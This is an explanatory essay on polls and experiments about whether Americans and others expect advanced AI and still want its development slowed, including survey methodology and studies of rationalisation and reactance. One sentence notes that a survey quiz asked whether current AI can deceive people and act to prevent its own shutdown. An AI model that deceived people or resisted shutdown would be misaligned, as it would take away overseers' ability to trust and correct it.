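# Public belief that advanced AI is inevitable and public support for slowing it

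## What surveys can measure: expectation, preference and influence

Most Americans expect companies to build advanced AI, and most want them to build it slowly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults. About three-quarters expected expert-level AI to arrive, meaning autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Nearly as many supported slow, heavily regulated development. If 75% of a sample give one answer and 73% give another, at least 48% must have given both, so most people in each group are also in the other.

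Observers have different explanations for why people believe advanced AI is inevitable and also support slowing it. Some see no conflict, since people can expect something and still object to its pace. Others think that believing AI is coming gradually weakens opposition, until people resign themselves to it or learn to like it. A more pessimistic view is that nobody can in practice stop AI development, whatever the public prefers.

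Much of the disagreement comes from the word "inevitable", which conflates three beliefs: a forecast that companies will build advanced AI, a preference about whether and how fast they should build it, and a belief about influence, namely that nothing people or governments do can change the outcome.

### Forecast, preference and influence

Someone who expects rain tomorrow may wish for sun and know that nobody can change the weather. A resident whose government plans a motorway past the house may likewise expect the road and not want it. But officials chose the route, and a public inquiry could move the road, a court could delay it, or a new government could cancel it. A resident who expects the road thinks these changes are unlikely, but need not think they are impossible.

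Any forecast about human decisions includes a guess about what other people will do. A respondent who says AI is coming may think that competition between companies and countries makes it unavoidable, or only that politicians will not intervene. Influence also comes in degrees. A resident who has given up on stopping a new road may still fight for noise barriers or a later start. Slowing AI covers any policy that makes development slower than it would otherwise be, such as licensing or testing before release, and a pause stops some development only temporarily. A person can favour all of these while assuming the technology will eventually arrive.

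Perceived inevitability is the belief that something will happen whatever people or governments do, which is stronger than expecting it to happen. Surveys rarely ask about it directly. Bryson Gillette uses the phrase "perceived inevitability" in summarising its results, but its respondents only forecast whether companies would develop advanced AI or something would prevent it.

Fatalism is the belief that action cannot change an outcome. An enthusiast who thinks AI will transform medicine no matter what anyone does is as much a fatalist as a pessimist who thinks disaster is unavoidable. Political scientists measure a related belief, political efficacy, in two parts. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it competently, and external efficacy is the belief that institutions will respond. Groskurth, Nießen and colleagues, in *An English-Language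 Adaptation and Validation of the Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)*, measure both with four statements that take a respondent less than 30 seconds. A retired lawyer may have high internal but low external efficacy, feeling able to argue about AI regulation but sure that Congress will not listen. Collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about a change, can be high even in someone who has little faith in their own letter or vote.

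It matters whether a survey question measures low external efficacy or fatalism about AI. Someone with low external efficacy may say that ordinary people have no influence over AI but still think Congress could halt a company's work if it chose to. A fatalist thinks Congress could not halt it either.

The idea behind this sort of fatalism is called technological determinism, which Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, defines as "the idea that technology autonomously drives history". On this view, inventions follow their own course and society adapts. The unofficial motto of Chicago's 1933 world's fair, recorded in the Encyclopedia of Chicago, was "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended part of this idea. He argued that technology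 advances along a single path, so that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and cited as evidence the many discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. But he limited the claim to societies that choose to pursue technology, and he called his position on its social effects "soft determinism" because other forces shape societies too. Even if he was right about the order of inventions, that order does not fix their speed. Most scholars of technology now stress the choices behind it, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), while public talk about AI remains deterministic, even among politicians who want to restrain it. Dotson fears a vicious circle in which citizens and officials who take technology's course as given stop trying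 to steer it, which then seems to prove them right.

### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is who answered. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to take surveys, and the pollster uses quotas or weights to match the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as an unusual interest in technology. Probability samples are expensive, and few studies of public opinion on AI use them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined the sampling methods of 112 studies and found that 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

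Opt-in panels also attract people who click through without reading. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 4% to 7% of respondents from such sources give bogus answers, and that these answers lean towards the positive option. Bogus answers at that rate can account for an entire result in which 5% hold some surprising view, though they hardly matter when 70% of a sample support a policy.

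The margin of error beside a poll's results covers only the luck of the draw. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. If a pollster repeated the whole exercise many times and worked out a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With 1,000 respondents it is then about 3 percentage points either way, and with 2,000 about 2.2. In a subgroup of 200 it is nearly 7, so a gap of five points between two small groups of voters may be chance. The formula applies to random samples. It takes no account of a skewed panel or a leading question.

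Wording can move answers by more than the margin of error. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on AI research, against 58% to 61% in polls by the company YouGov, and suggested that its own more neutral wording might explain the gap. Agree-or-disagree questions can also skew results, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or to save effort. A poll that asks whether people agree that AI is unstoppable will therefore tend to find more fatalism than one that makes them choose between two opposite statements. The same bias affects measures of political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence government. *Political grief and ambiguous loss in a threatened democracy*, a study of Israelis during the country's judicial reform, used the standard item "People like me don't have any say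 about what the government does". Agreeing with it signals powerlessness, so the habit of agreeing makes the public look more resigned than it is.

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues note that when the polling company Ipsos added an invented politician to a survey, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about the candidate. A "don't know" option lets such people say so, yet only 11% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database of AI surveys offered one. The risk of uninformed answers is greater with an unfamiliar subject such as superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

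Some pollsters deal with this by explaining the subject first. Bryson Gillette's respondents, for example, gave their views after reading a description of expert-level AI, which said that its proponents promise benefits and its critics warn of risks. Answers collected this way are useful, but they show what people think after a short briefing, which differs from what they would have said unprompted. People who later quote the figure often don't mention the briefing.

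A sponsor's interests tend to show in the choice of questions and headline. Bryson Gillette gave its slides a neutral title, while the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, published the same percentages in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The full tables are a better guide than either summary. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example of what a selective summary can leave out. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults thought that AI brought more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43%, the largest group, thought that the risks and benefits were equal. A newspaper could truthfully report that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one without mentioning the 43%.

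People can tell a pollster they support a law without having to act on that support. Polls provide much less information about issue salience, which is how much an issue affects the way people vote or act, than about which side people take. Researchers have rarely studied this part of AI opinion. In the same database, 88% of questions concern what people know or believe about AI, and 7% concern what they do.

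### Why experiments can show cause

An ordinary poll can show that two beliefs go together, but it is poorly suited to showing which one causes the other. Suppose a poll finds that people who think AI is unstoppable are also less opposed to it. Their belief may have reduced their opposition. Or they may have liked AI from the start and so found its success easy to believe in, or they may work in technology companies, where both attitudes are common.

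A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving respondents different texts or wordings. For *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups. One group read no message. Each of the others read either an encouraging or a discouraging message about one of three things: people's ability to take part in climate politics (internal efficacy), the government's readiness to respond (external efficacy), or the power of political action to limit climate change (response efficacy). Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, party and prior opinion, so a difference in their later answers that is too large for chance must come from the messages. The researchers also measured the three beliefs to see whether a message changed people's political intentions by changing those beliefs.

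Survey experiments usually measure the effect of one short text a few minutes after people read it, often on what they say they intend to do. Years of hearing that AI is coming may have a larger effect. If those years had already changed people's views before the experiment began, one more message would change little, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that such talk has no effect.

### What each view predicts

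If people can expect advanced AI and still oppose its pace, support for slowing it should be about as high among those who think it is coming as among those who doubt it. When asked separately, many who expect it should also say that laws could change how fast it comes. In an experiment, telling people that advanced AI is on its way should leave their support for slowing it unchanged or even increase it, since some people respond with reactance, meaning that they become more opposed when they feel a choice is being taken from them. A steady fall in support as belief in inevitability rises would be evidence against this view.

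Belief that advanced AI is inevitable could make people who want to slow it give up or give in. People who give up stop acting on their preference but would still tell a pollster that they want a pause, so a survey of preferences cannot detect them. The signs would be little belief that their actions matter, few letters to representatives and little weight on AI when voting. People who give in change the preference itself, through what psychologists call anticipatory rationalisation: they come to like an outcome more, or dislike it less, because it seems likely. If this happens, support for slowing AI should be weaker among people who feel more certain that it is coming, and an experimental message that stresses inevitability should reduce support. A large majority for slowing is therefore some evidence that most people have not given in, but it does not show whether they have given up.

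The claim that nobody can in practice stop AI development is about companies, governments and the competition between them, so surveys cannot prove or refute it. Even a unanimous public could be wrong to accept or reject it. The claim is compatible with either of the other views, because people can oppose something they cannot prevent, or become resigned to it. If it is true, large majorities for slowing AI should produce few effective laws, and the laws that do pass should affect where companies develop AI, or which companies lead, more than how fast the technology advances. A government that believes its voters are resigned to AI has less reason to attempt a law, so widespread fatalism could help make the claim true even if a determined public could have made it false.

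## The view that people can expect advanced AI and still want it slowed

On this view, the two majorities need no special explanation, since people often expect others to do things they object to. The best evidence is a survey that the communications firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, because it asked the same 2,000 US adults both questions.

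### What respondents read and answered

The firm recruited people by text message and from an online panel, then weighted the results to match the national population. It says it selected everyone at random, but a random draw from a panel still reaches only people who joined it.

Respondents read a description of each technology before answering questions about it. The description of expert-level AI gave examples such as running a research project from start to finish without human guidance, treating patients as well as specialist doctors, and drafting binding contracts. It named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on such systems. The description of superhuman AI covered machines that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of themselves. Respondents also read in this description that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman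 AI could take months or even weeks.

People then rated benefits and risks as reasons for or against development, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

When the firm asked how development would go, 75% expected companies to build expert-level AI, 15% expected something to prevent it and 10% were unsure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%. About half expected companies to build expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

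Most respondents still wanted AI development slowed. In total, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. On a separate question, 17% said nobody should ever build expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted developers to wait until they could show it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said it should never be built. Only 5% wanted either technology built as quickly as possible.

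### How many people must hold both opinions

Bryson Gillette published totals for each question but no table showing how forecasts and preferences overlapped. The totals still give a range for the overlap. If *a*% of a sample hold one opinion and *b*% hold another, then at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% and at most the smaller of *a*% and *b*% hold both.

The share of people who both expect expert-level AI and want slow development could be from 48% to 73%. For superhuman AI and an immediate pause, the share could be from 31% to 64%. The lowest figures would be right only if everyone who doubts that AI is coming wanted it slowed, which would be odd. If the two opinions were unrelated, the shares would be about 55% and 43%.

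At least 48% of respondents both expected expert-level AI and wanted slow development, which is at least 64% of those who expected it. Only 12% of the whole sample opposed slow development, so opponents made up at most 16% of those who expected expert-level AI. The result for superhuman AI is weaker. At least 31% of respondents both expected it and wanted a pause, but this is less than half of the 67% who expected it, so the totals do not guarantee that most of them wanted a pause.

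Expecting a technology is arguably compatible with wanting companies to build it carefully. The answers about safeguards are a harder test because the forecast and the preference concern the same thing. About half the sample expected minimal safeguards and 73% wanted heavy regulation, so at least 23% must have expected roughly the opposite of what they wanted. People who had adjusted their wishes to fit their expectations would not have answered this way.

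These calculations assume that the whole sample was asked each question. The firm does not report splitting the sample, but it also does not report how many people answered each question. A random split would matter little, because each half would represent the same public, though the margin of error would grow from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Excluding people who know little about AI would matter more, but the tables include respondents who reported no knowledge of AI.

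A bigger worry is respondents who agree with whatever they are asked. People rated each policy separately, so they could support policies that contradict one another. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular approach, so some must have supported both. Anyone who says yes to everything inflates the 73%, and each point of inflation in either total lowers the minimum overlap by a point.

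### Do people who know more accept AI more?

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what current AI can do. People who got 12 to 16 answers right counted as high scorers, 8 to 11 as moderate, and 7 or fewer as low. Among high scorers 86% expected expert-level AI, against 59% of low scorers. The wish for caution rose with the score too. The results for superhuman AI show both patterns:

| Quiz score | Share of sample | Expected companies to build superhuman AI | Wanted it never, or only once confirmed safe | Minimum holding both |
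|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 77% | 72% | 49% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 64% | 30% |
| Low | 15% | 54% | 49% | 3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 67% | 64% | 31% |

The corresponding table for expert-level AI contains a mistake. The high scorers' answers add up to 109%, including 71% who wanted caution. Based on the total for the whole sample, the correct figure for caution is probably about 62%, which is still above the 58% of moderate scorers and the 45% of low scorers.

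Here the groups most sure that AI is coming are the least relaxed about it, when they should be the most relaxed if expecting AI made people accept it. Asked who should decide how to develop expert-level AI, low scorers were also the only group to choose the technology companies building it more often than any other answer. These results count against a simple version of fatalism, in which believing that AI is coming weakens opposition across the whole public.

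The difference between high and low scorers does not settle the matter, because it does not show how expecting superhuman AI relates to wanting caution within each group. Suppose that among high scorers, 67% of those who expect superhuman AI want caution, against 87% of those who do not expect it, and that among low scorers the figures are 40% and 60%. These invented numbers can reproduce the table's 72% and 49%. Yet within both groups, people who expect superhuman AI are 20 points less likely to want caution, as we would expect under anticipatory rationalisation. Ruling this out would require comparing the preferences of people who do and do not expect superhuman AI, among respondents with similar knowledge.

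Factors other than knowledge could also produce the pattern. One is age. People aged 55 and over made up 47% of high scorers and were more likely than younger people to expect expert-level AI (79% to 72%), and those who wanted caution tended to be older. Another is the content of the quiz. It tested whether respondents knew that current AI can deceive people, which fewer than half did, and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, which even fewer did. A high score therefore partly measures awareness of AI's dangers, which very likely goes with caution.

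Careless answers could also affect the results. Someone who clicks at random will usually fail the quiz and answer the other questions at random too, which pulls the low scorers' figures towards the middle. The Pew Research Center found a 4% to 7% rate of bogus answers in opt-in samples. If that rate applied here and all those respondents landed in the low group, they would make up between a quarter and nearly half of it.

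Among people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 71% expected expert-level AI, compared with 78% of those who claimed a working knowledge. A quarter of the first group thought something would prevent it, and 46% supported unrestricted development, far more than in the sample as a whole. Some of them may be keen on AI and worried that regulators will get in the way, and others may overrate their knowledge. Either way, their lower expectations and greater support are hard to reconcile with the idea that people warm to AI because they think it is coming.

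Men and women were about equally likely to expect expert-level AI, at 76% and 74%. But women made up 56% of those who wanted caution about it, and men made up 64% of those content to let development continue as it is, so expectations don't explain the difference in preference.

One comparison favours the rival view that people's wishes follow their forecasts. Fewer people expected superhuman AI than expert-level AI (67% against 75%), and more wanted caution about it (64% against 57%). But superhuman AI is also more frightening, which seems enough to explain the difference.

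### Expecting AI and believing that nobody can stop it

A more basic objection is that the survey asked for a forecast, so the 75% includes both people who think Congress could stop expert-level AI but won't and people who think no law could make a difference. The other answer combined prevention by government with prevention by the limits of the technology, so people could choose it because they expect engineers to fail, even if they have no faith in regulators.

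The 75% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of people who think expert-level AI is inevitable, because anyone who thinks so should also expect it. The true share could be far lower. The results are also consistent with the opposing view, since 27% did not support slow development. If one American in five thought AI unstoppable, all of them could have stopped wanting it slowed, and Bryson Gillette would have obtained the same totals.

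The survey shows that a great many people can expect AI and still want it slowed. The claim that most needs testing is that people who think AI is unstoppable still want it slowed, and the survey does not establish that. A pollster could test it by also asking whether governments could prevent companies from building expert-level AI if they chose to, then comparing support for slowing between those who answer yes and those who answer no.

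There is weak evidence that many respondents still thought political control was possible. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they put international scientific organisations first and national regulators a close second. The evidence is weak because people can say who ought to be in charge without believing that those bodies ever will be.

### The sponsor and the descriptions

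The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policies that its survey found popular, and it presented the results as "a clear mandate for policymakers". It therefore has an obvious interest in finding high support for regulation. It has less to gain from finding that many people expect advanced AI, since that belief doesn't obviously help a campaign to slow it. The risk of bias is therefore greatest for the 73% and 64% figures, but other pollsters have found similar preferences. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

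The descriptions that respondents read could have raised both their expectation of advanced AI and their support for slowing it. Reading that four large companies are actively working on expert-level AI gives people a new reason to forecast that it will arrive, and reading about machines that outmanoeuvre human organisations gives them a new reason to want a pause. The text mentioned benefits as well as risks, but that balance does not make it neutral about whether such AI is likely to arrive.

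Small biases would matter much more for the superhuman AI result than for the expert-level one. If the descriptions raised every total by ten points, the true minimum share of people who expect expert-level AI and want slow development would fall from 48% to 28%, which is still a lot of people. The minimum for superhuman AI and the pause would fall from 31% to 11%.

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a survey from two years earlier, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence, deliberately leaving all three terms undefined. People expected advanced AI within a few years, but they also supported a six-month pause on some kinds of development and public campaigns to slow AI down. The researchers concluded that people wanted development to slow but not stop, which is close to the view described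 here.

In those results, the typical arrival date leaves out everyone who answered that the technology would never arrive, so it describes only people who expected it to arrive. The percentages for the agree-or-disagree questions leave out people with no opinion. Both choices make the public look more decided than it was.

The choice of survey panel can matter as much as the wording. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked two samples of Americans the same questions in late 2024. The first came from Ipsos and other large panels and was balanced on age, education, income and other traits. The second came from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. A ban on developing sentient AI had 66% support in the first sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. The Prolific respondents had more experience with AI and saw less risk in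 it, and differences in age, income or politics did not reliably explain the gap. If the 73% were nine points too high, the minimum overlap for expert-level AI would fall to 39%.

### Expectations in other countries

Whether most people expect advanced AI may depend on the country, the year and the question. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of adults in Sweden, conducted between June and October 2024, in which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled people responded. Only 28% thought AI would lead to computers or robots able to do every type of job as well as humans, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. A much larger share, 83%, expected major medical breakthroughs.

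Wording probably accounts for much of the gap between 28% in Sweden and 75% in the United States, although the countries differ and the surveys were more than a year of AI progress apart. The Swedish question covered "all types of jobs", which includes plumbing and childcare, whereas the American respondents considered skilled work across "a wide range of tasks". Wording may also explain why more Swedish respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at every job, even though superintelligence sounds harder to achieve. The Swedish researchers suspect that their wording encouraged scepticism, and they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Those researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines being able to take over all occupations until 2116.

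Fors Connolly and colleagues found that many people expected outcomes they are unlikely to have wanted. They grouped respondents by the pattern of their answers. In the second-largest group, 42% of the sample, most people expected medical breakthroughs, but 70% expected mass unemployment and 69% expected a serious deterioration of democracy. Expecting mass unemployment is weak evidence that someone has come to terms with AI. The study did not ask whether people wanted AI slowed, so it cannot show whether those who expected these outcomes did.

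The Swedish researchers worry that people who think transformative AI is unlikely will see little reason to invest in safety measures. This fits the American quiz results, in which the low scorers were the least convinced that AI was coming and the least interested in restraining it. If their doubt explains their lack of interest, persuading doubters that advanced AI is coming would increase support for slowing it.

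The polling company Public First found that 47% of adults in Britain believed AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, while 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. At least 26% therefore believed the first without endorsing the second. The comparison is loose because the questions concern different levels of AI, those who did not endorse superintelligence include the undecided, and believing that AI could reach human level is weaker than believing that it will.

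### Thinking it is too late and still wanting safeguards

People who say outright that nobody can stop AI are the best test of this view, and they appear in the responses to a reader poll by Live Science, a science news website. Afifi-Sabet introduced the poll in alarming terms, asking readers in *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". When Live Science reported the results in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 1,787 readers had voted. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought the question did not matter because AI would never get that far.

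The article's headline, that readers believed it was too late to stop AI, was based on the comments. None of the four answers the article reported, which cover 90% of the votes, was that it is too late. Most voters wanted AI stopped or delayed, while most commenters thought it was too late. Some people probably voted for a stop or delay and also commented that it was too late. Readers chose to take part, so neither the votes nor the comments represent the public.

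At least one commenter held both opinions. In a single comment, this person called AI an international arms race, wrote that there is "not a good way to stop it", and called safeguards necessary. When another reader suggested heavy taxes on the largest models, to shift companies towards smaller ones that people could run themselves, the commenter called these good ideas. Others sounded resigned. One wrote "It is too late" and was thankful to be too old to see the results.

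## The view that belief in inevitability makes people give up or give in

People who believe AI is inevitable may give up, meaning they don't act because it looks pointless, or give in, meaning they come to mind AI less. The Live Science commenter who was thankful to be too old to see the results of AI may have given up without giving in, since this person may still have wanted companies to stop. Writers who warn about talk of inevitability often don't distinguish between the two, and most of the experiments that seem to support them are about giving in.

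### How someone can stop acting without changing their mind

Suppose a voter would pay $2,000 to see AI development slowed, perhaps because she fears for her job. A campaign asks her to spend an evening lobbying her representative, and she values the evening at $40. For her, the value of taking part is

stake × perceived chance that collective effort changes the outcome − cost

A person might value slowing AI at $2,000 and face a $40 cost to take part in a campaign for it. If she thinks the campaign has a 5% chance of success, taking part is worth $2,000 × 0.05 − $40 = $60, and she goes. If a year of headlines about unstoppable AI lowers her estimate to 0.5%, taking part is worth $2,000 × 0.005 − $40 = −$30, and she stays at home, even though slowing AI is still worth $2,000 to her. She breaks even at a 2% chance, which is $40 divided by $2,000.

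As people lose hope, attendance at meetings and marches should fall before petition signatures do, because signing takes less time. Signing a petition that takes a dollar's worth of her time is still worth a net $9 at the lower chance. Answers to pollsters should hold up longest because they take almost no time. A larger stake also gives people more reason to act, unless they think the chance is zero. Someone who puts the stake at $20,000 would find the evening worth a net $60 even at a 0.5% chance.

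The formula overstates what one person gains by taking part, because the 5% applies to the whole campaign. If 10,000 people take part and each contributes equally, her own evening is worth one cent to her before she subtracts the $40. A strictly selfish person would never go, however hopeful. People who do go must care about something else, such as duty, the company of others or the benefit to everyone. If a million people each had $2,000 at stake and she cared about them all equally, her evening would be worth about $10,000 at the higher chance and $1,000 at the lower, and she would go either way. Pessimism should therefore discourage people who act on principle less than people who join only when a campaign looks likely to win.

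Giving in changes a different part of the formula, the value of slowing AI. If the voter comes to object to AI less, so that slowing it is worth only $600 to her, going to the meeting is worth −$10 even at a 5% chance. She stays home in this case too, so her absence does not show whether she gave up or gave in.

### The argument that talk of inevitability demobilises people

In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025) asked why companies are racing to build AI in a way that he thinks nobody is comfortable with. He answered that many people believe it is inevitable, which he called "a self-fulfilling prophecy that breeds fatalism". He contrasted this with believing that something is difficult, which acknowledges the obstacles but lets people look for another path. In the voter's calculation, there is still a small chance of changing a course that is difficult to change, but no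 chance if the course is inevitable. Harris cited the nuclear test ban treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as cases in which countries changed a course that people could have called inevitable.

In a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris also said that people who hear about many different AI risks feel overwhelmed and shut down. This could happen even to someone who thinks governments could easily stop AI, so reassuring people that AI is stoppable might not help.

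The blogger Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that people who take superintelligence as given don't notice that preventing it is an option, and look instead for laws and technical safeguards that would make its arrival go well. He also accuses believers of sliding from the claim that machines will surpass humans within a million years to the claim that we may as well build such machines today. But the people he describes are AI executives, national-security officials and AI safety researchers. Much of the public does see prevention as an option, given that 30% of Bryson Gillette's respondents said nobody should ever build superhuman AI. If Borretti is right, the belief's effect on specialists and officials may matter more than its effect on voters. For example, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings, reports that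 Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible because AI was inevitable.

Other writers focus on who gains from the belief. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, published in The Convivial Society, L. M. Sacasas uses "manufactured inevitability" to mean making AI so hard to avoid that its adoption seems settled. His examples include Ohio State University's decision to mandate the use of AI and software updates that add AI features nobody requested. He suggests that people who truly believed AI was inevitable would feel less need to impose it. He also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves those who believe it of responsibility. This applies at least as much to the engineers and managers who make the decisions as to the public.

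*The inevitability fetish*, an essay by jodi7768, separates three messages that talk of inevitability combines: you can't stop AI, you should not stop it, and you should build and spread it as fast as you can. The essay points out that few people conclude from the certainty of death that it should come sooner. Someone who accepts only the first message has reason to give up, while someone who accepts the second has given in. The essay also notes that the claim of inevitability can discourage opponents and reassure investors that their money is going into something real.

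Amy Westervelt (2026), in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, is more annoyed by moderates than by pundits who tell people to stop being alarmist. She says moderates admit that climate change or an AI takeover would be a crisis but call it inevitable, when she thinks different choices would avoid it. Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises readers to ask who benefits when people believe a technology executive's forecast, whether it is a promise or a prediction of catastrophe.

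These arguments give good reasons to think that AI companies would benefit from a resigned public, but they do not show that the public is resigned. In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026) similarly complains that talk of inevitability makes human decisions look like fate. But she also reports that a study by the institute she leads at King's College London confirmed resistance among the British public to the rapid imposition of AI. If the message of inevitability were working as its critics fear, the study should have found less resistance.

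### Experiments on liking what seems likely

People who expect something to happen also tend to want it. In the 1980 US presidential election, for example, expecting Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter to win correlated at about 0.5 with preferring him. People may come to want what they expect (anticipatory rationalisation) or expect what they want (wishful thinking). To tell these apart, researchers have to change people's expectations and see whether their wishes follow.

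*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each respondent read a prediction of the result, attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. Depending on the version, the prediction was a 51–43 or 49–45 win for Al Gore, a 47–47 tie, or a win for George W. Bush by either of those margins. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's election would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

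Republicans rated Gore as more desirable when the experts had him further ahead, and Bush as less desirable when Bush was behind. Kay and colleagues call warming to an unwelcome outcome a "sweet lemon" rationalisation and cooling on a welcome one "sour grapes". Democrats also rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They rated Bush higher as his chances rose, but this trend was weaker, and chance alone would produce one that large about 7 times in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5. People who supported neither party showed no reliable shift.

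Kay and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the survey. A forecast that Bush will get 51% of the vote also implies that he is popular, so respondents might have been following the crowd. Some also handed their answers directly to a researcher and may have wanted to make a good impression.

The second study avoided both problems. In a mass-testing session, 203 Stanford students, who took part anonymously, read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated how desirable the change would be on a scale from 1 to 15. When the change was large, they rated an increase as less bad the likelier it was, and a decrease as less good the less likely it was. When it was small, the odds made no reliable difference to their ratings.

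These experiments show that expectations can shape wishes, but only to a limited extent. The students rated a decrease above an increase whatever the odds, and in the election study a respondent's party mattered far more than the forecast. People disliked a bad outcome less when they expected it, but they still disliked it. An effect of this kind could move some people from strong to mild support for slowing AI, but it seems unlikely to turn a public that favours slow development by 73% to 12% into one that opposes it.

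Both studies also found rationalisation only among people with something at stake. Kay and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier study, which asked students about matters such as higher prices for sports tickets, did not find the effect. If the same is true of AI, the people most at risk of talking themselves into accepting it would be those who care most about it, such as illustrators whose income it threatens. People who seldom think about AI, like the voters who backed neither party, would have no need to rationalise it.

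Wanting advanced AI could also lead people to believe it is inevitable. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017), a study of 900 people during the 2016 US presidential election, found a desirability bias, in which what people wanted affected how they revised their beliefs about who would win. So a poll showing that people who expect advanced AI also favor it would be poor evidence that belief in inevitability makes people give in.

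### Acceptance rises when a change takes effect

People adjust further once a change they expected takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of San Franciscans facing a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario facing a smoking restriction, and Americans awaiting Donald Trump's presidency. In each study, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They already expected the change, so expectation alone cannot explain the increase.

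This suggests that polls taken before a technology arrives overstate how much people will object to it afterwards. But advanced AI has no single start date. It reaches people gradually, through a new feature in a search engine or a new rule at work, so they may also come to accept it gradually. Sacasas describes AI being built into products and university requirements, and each of these changes takes effect on its own date. If the field studies are a guide, such changes could reduce opposition more than years of speeches about the future.

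The same finding is somewhat encouraging for people who want AI slowed. Two of the three changes studied were government restrictions, as a licensing law or a pause would be. Some opponents of such a measure would probably mind it less within days of its taking effect.

### Why some restrictions provoke resistance

People sometimes resist a change that takes away a choice instead of rationalising it, a response called reactance. In a classic experiment, people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they might escape it.

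Researchers told 76 students that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely come into effect. The third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the expert advice, those who read that the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who read that it was probable were less favourable. These differences appeared among students who drove often but not among those who seldom drove.

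Another possible explanation was that people might treat certainty as a sign that a law is a good idea, since nobody seems to be fighting it. To test this, a second experiment had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Both versions gave the same hints about the law's merits, but only the American ban would apply to the readers. Those who read about the American ban valued phone use less than those who read about the Indian one when the ban was certain to take effect, and more when it was uncertain. This resistance appeared even when officials had only a small chance of rejecting the ban, and a reasonable chance made no reliable difference.

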